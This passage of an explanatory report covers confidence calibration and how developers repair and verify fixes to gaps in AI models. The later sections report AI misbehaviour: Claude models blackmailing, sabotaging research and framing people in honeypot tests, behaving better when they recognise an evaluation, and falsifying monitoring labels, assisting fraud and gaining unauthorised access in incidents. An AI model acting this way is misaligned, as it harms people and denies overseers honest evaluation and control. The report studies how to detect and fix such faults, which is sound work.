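This expected penalty is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. However, if the penalty is used alone, a model can avoid it entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns of this incentive. Adding one point for a right answer removes it. With *c* = *p*, the expected total is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

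Leng and colleagues instead changed the reward so that high stated confidence raises it only when an answer scores better than a running average. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA directly, ECE was 4.6% with this change and 17.3% with ordinary PPO. AUROC was 0.58 with both, so the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely but was no more useful for deciding which answers to check.

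Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss on the decision token that keeps confidence high when the answer is right and pushes it towards an even split between the options when the answer is wrong. On OpenBookQA and XSTest, the two tests left out of training, the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 1.8% and 6.4%, compared with 4.9% and 13.5% for ordinary GRPO. It was also slightly more accurate on both.

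Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared this with temperature scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and softens all its probabilities with a single constant. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test left out of the training.

| Model | Same datasets: before | Scaled | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: before | Scaled | Fine-tuned |
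|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning helped on ARC-Challenge in all four models, but temperature scaling did about as well or better in two of them and takes far less compute. However, temperature scaling softens every probability using a single constant, so it cannot repair a blind spot in a model that is well calibrated elsewhere without making it underconfident on familiar questions.

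*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained two small mathematics models that matched or beat GRPO's accuracy without its loss of calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the shortage of cautious answers that limits reinforcement learning. Its method first teaches the model to state a wider range of confidence levels, using targets based on the model's own sampled answers. This improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks.

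The gains carry over to new datasets, but the new datasets in these studies were only mildly unfamiliar. OpenBookQA, XSTest and ARC-Challenge are in English and use fixed options, and the Qwen3 starting model was more accurate on OpenBookQA than on CommonsenseQA, the dataset used to train it. A model could improve on all three and still be overconfident in Hausa or on regional law. To find out, a developer would have to leave a whole language or subject out of the calibration training, then measure ECE and AUROC on it.

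## Repairing a gap and checking the repair

A developer who has found a gap needs to know its cause, because the same fault can call for different repairs. For example, before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that a tool that describes the model's internal activations in words traced this behavior to malformed fine-tuning data. Adding more English examples might have hidden the behavior but would have left the faulty data in place.

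### Choosing a repair

When a base model handles a language or subject badly even with solved examples in the prompt and repeated tries, a suitable repair is to loosen the pretraining data filter for that material or collect more of it, then continue pretraining. Filling a small gap has little effect on the rest of the mix. For example, raising a language from 0.1% to 1% of the tokens gives the model ten times as much of it and takes less than 1% from everything else. Finding that much good text is difficult, and the extra training is expensive.

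Adding tuning examples takes far fewer resources, and it is suitable when the base model has an ability that the tuned model doesn't use in some setting or format. It is a poor way to supply missing facts, because it can teach the model to answer confidently without knowing them.

If the reward gives faulty answers higher scores, training on good examples is not enough, because later reinforcement learning will push the model back towards the fault. The developer then has to change the reward, as OpenAI did when it removed the one that caused the goblin habit. A new reward affects every prompt it scores, so the developer needs to check widely for side effects.

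A search tool suits facts that are missing from the training data or that change after the cutoff. It works only if the documents exist and the model searches for them. Searching on every question in the affected slice is safer than searching only when the model's confidence is low, because the model may be confidently wrong on many of the questions that need a search.

An instruction in the system prompt is the quickest repair, and developers often use it while they prepare another. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes unusual machine-learning experiments in which Claude kept changing several variables between runs without mentioning it. Breunig wrote a set of working rules, including one to change a single variable at a time, which "largely fixed" the problem. This is one user's experience, without measurements. An instruction helps only in the applications that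 include it, and someone has to know about the fault to write it.

A model can reasonably abstain when wrong answers are dangerous and a better repair is months away. The application needs a way to recognise the slice, such as a language detector, because a confidence threshold may not separate it from familiar material. The drawback is that users in that slice get no answer.

Finally, a developer can publish the limitation. The weakness remains, and the warning helps only people who read it. Doing so is most useful for gaps that would cost too much to repair or that turn up just before a release.

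### How Anthropic repaired the blackmail problem

Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct was chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues blamed this gap for the model's blackmail in test scenarios. They tried several ways to close the gap and compared them using three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

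The researchers first tried training on examples close to the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was also poor at scoring conduct in such settings, so a developer can't assume that an existing reward model will help repair a gap.

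They then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the answers. They generated the answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The model still made the right choice in every transcript, but it now tended to explain its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%.

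The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model has no tools and takes no action. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved honeypot data.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
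| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Changing the form was not enough by itself. In the last step of building the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Leaving out only an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, gave a rate of 2%, which was higher than with the full process but within the margin of error.

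Another approach was to change what the model learned about AIs before chat training. The researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with much less training. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, so the model can't have improved by copying the right answer to the test.

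The gains from the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, and behaviour improved further during it. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that faulty rewards had not caused the original problem. But they used only training tasks aimed at preventing harm, so the result is weak evidence about whether other training, such as coding, contributed.

In their summary, they call the benefit of adding unused tool definitions substantial, but in the detailed results they report a "small but significant" increase in how quickly the model improved during training. The change also made the system prompts longer and more varied, so the tool definitions may not account for all of the increase. The result is still useful evidence for anyone repairing a similar gap, because the users' requests stayed the same and the change was easy to make.

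### Why a better score can mislead

Training on scenarios like the honeypots improved the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on the advice data produced better results on those audits too, with a tenth or less of the tokens.

A likely explanation is that the honeypots were only a small sample of the situations in which an agent could misbehave. Before the repair, the score on this sample gave some indication of how the model would act elsewhere. Training on thousands of similar examples can teach the model to recognise a familiar plot, such as an AI that faces shutdown and discovers a useful secret, and to behave well when it appears. The score then improves even if the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't change. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the remaining problem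 harder to detect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

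A model can also pass a test by recognising that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers altered its internal activations to make it less aware of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention only partly suppressed this awareness, so the true rate may have been higher. A developer checking a repair therefore needs at least one test that the model is unlikely to recognise, such as one that replays user conversations.

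### A check with three sets

These results suggest a procedure for checking any repair:

1. Collect test items from the affected slice and divide them at random into a repair set and a reserved set. Keep variants of the same item together.
2. Write a third test of the same ability in a different form, for example with other tools, topics or lengths of conversation.
3. Run the old model on all three sets.
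4. Make the repair using only the repair set.
5. Run the new model on all three sets, then on every slice that earlier audits covered.

The third step matters most when the developer has collected only failures. If the model gets each question right half the time, it would score about 50% on a second run of the questions it failed, even without any repair.

As an example, suppose a model used as an agent completes only half of the requests that people make in Swahili. The developer divides 800 requests about travel bookings into two sets of 400, and writes 400 requests about medical appointments that involve longer messages and a different tool. After fine-tuning on examples built from the repair set, the results are:

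| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Reserved set | 50% | 72% | +22 points |
| Third test | 50% | 54% | +4 points |

The repair set alone would overstate the result by suggesting that the developer had closed most of the gap. Of the 30 points gained on that set, 8 did not carry over even to similar requests, so the model probably learned them from the particular items. Another 18 carried over to new booking requests but not to medical appointments. Only 4 carried over to the third test, on medical appointments, and even that gain is uncertain. If 44 requests went from failure to success and 28 went the other way, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the true gain is probably between 0 and 8.

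The developer should then look for broader training data rather than more booking requests. But if the developer uses the third test to choose between repairs, it is no longer an independent check. With this margin of error, the best of 20 useless repairs would show a gain of about 4 points by luck, so the developer would need new questions to confirm the gain.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study with this kind of separation. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed repairs for ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers chose among the leading repairs using another benchmark, which they had hidden from the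 agents. They then tested the chosen repair with Petri, the automated auditing tool, which they had not used to make the choice.

For all ten faults, the repair that scored highest on the agents' own benchmarks also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. These repairs also reduced the fault in nearly all of the Petri audits. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A repair set that covers several forms of a fault is therefore better than a larger set of similar cases.

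The study also shows why developers should look at side effects together. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell after all ten repairs, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each repair still passed the researchers' check because its drop was within the margin of error, which was roughly 11 to 13 points with only 200 prompts. If the repairs had no real effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). The true figure is somewhat higher because the repairs shared five starting models, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. Scores on school mathematics also fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking.

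### Repairing a reward model for one country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* describes a cultural repair that caused harm elsewhere. The researchers adapted a general reward model to raters in each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They trained one version on all of a country's comparisons and another on only those where its raters disagreed with the general model, since these seemed to contain what was distinctive about the country. Their own method, SCPO, also favours these disagreements but gives less weight to the strongest ones, which may be errors or extreme opinions.

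The table shows how often each version predicted the raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The general model scores 0% in the last column by definition.

| Reward model | All comparisons | Comparisons on which raters disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Trained on all comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |
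| SCPO with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on disagreements gave the best result in the last column, but its overall accuracy was worse than guessing. The published averages imply that a model trained this way reversed the general model's choice in about 63% of cases where the raters disagreed with the general model and about 64% of cases where they agreed. It had apparently learned to contradict the general model, but almost nothing about what people in each country preferred.

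SCPO avoided this failure, but it was only 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training on all the comparisons. That difference is uncertain because some countries had few raters. The researchers included countries with just over 20 raters and reserved about 15% of raters for testing, so a country's test group could have only three or four people. For a larger reward model from the Tülu 3 project, average accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.8% with tuned settings, and accuracy for Canada fell from 68.8% to 63.3%. Using only the weighting, without selecting disagreements, gave an average of 63.0%.

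The researchers also ran a different kind of test, comparing the reward models' scores with national survey answers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SCPO raised the average for Australia, Canada, Chile and Mexico from 83.0 to 89.7, although Australia's score fell slightly. They left out New Zealand and Israel because SCPO had not beaten ordinary training there on the first test. Leaving them out makes the result less useful as an independent check, because a third test needs to include the cases where the repair had seemed to fail.

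A developer would still have to test a language model trained with the repaired reward model. Also, a reward model for Mexico that improves on English prompts may not help people who write in Spanish.

### How well repairs carry over

In December 2026, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results from the honeypot scenarios, where even thousands of good examples had little effect outside the situations they covered.

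The advice data and the fictional stories are evidence that training can carry over to very different situations. Anthropic has used these methods for every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, though it has no systematic evidence of how they work at different model sizes. The study of automated repairs also suggests that training can carry over, and its repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. But it covered only faults for which good benchmarks already existed. A developer with a newly discovered gap would have to build several tests before automated agents could begin repairing it.

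Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% is probably too high because the agents had used Petri to choose among their attempts. The experiment also had no separate final test like the one for the smaller models.

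Serious faults have also appeared in models released after the newer training began. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

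More examples of good conduct may not fix these problems. A model's willingness to cause harm to complete a task could come from a gap in training coverage or from rewards for finishing tasks by any means. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such rewards. A developer could test the second explanation by training two copies of a model, one with the suspected tasks and one without, and comparing their behavior.
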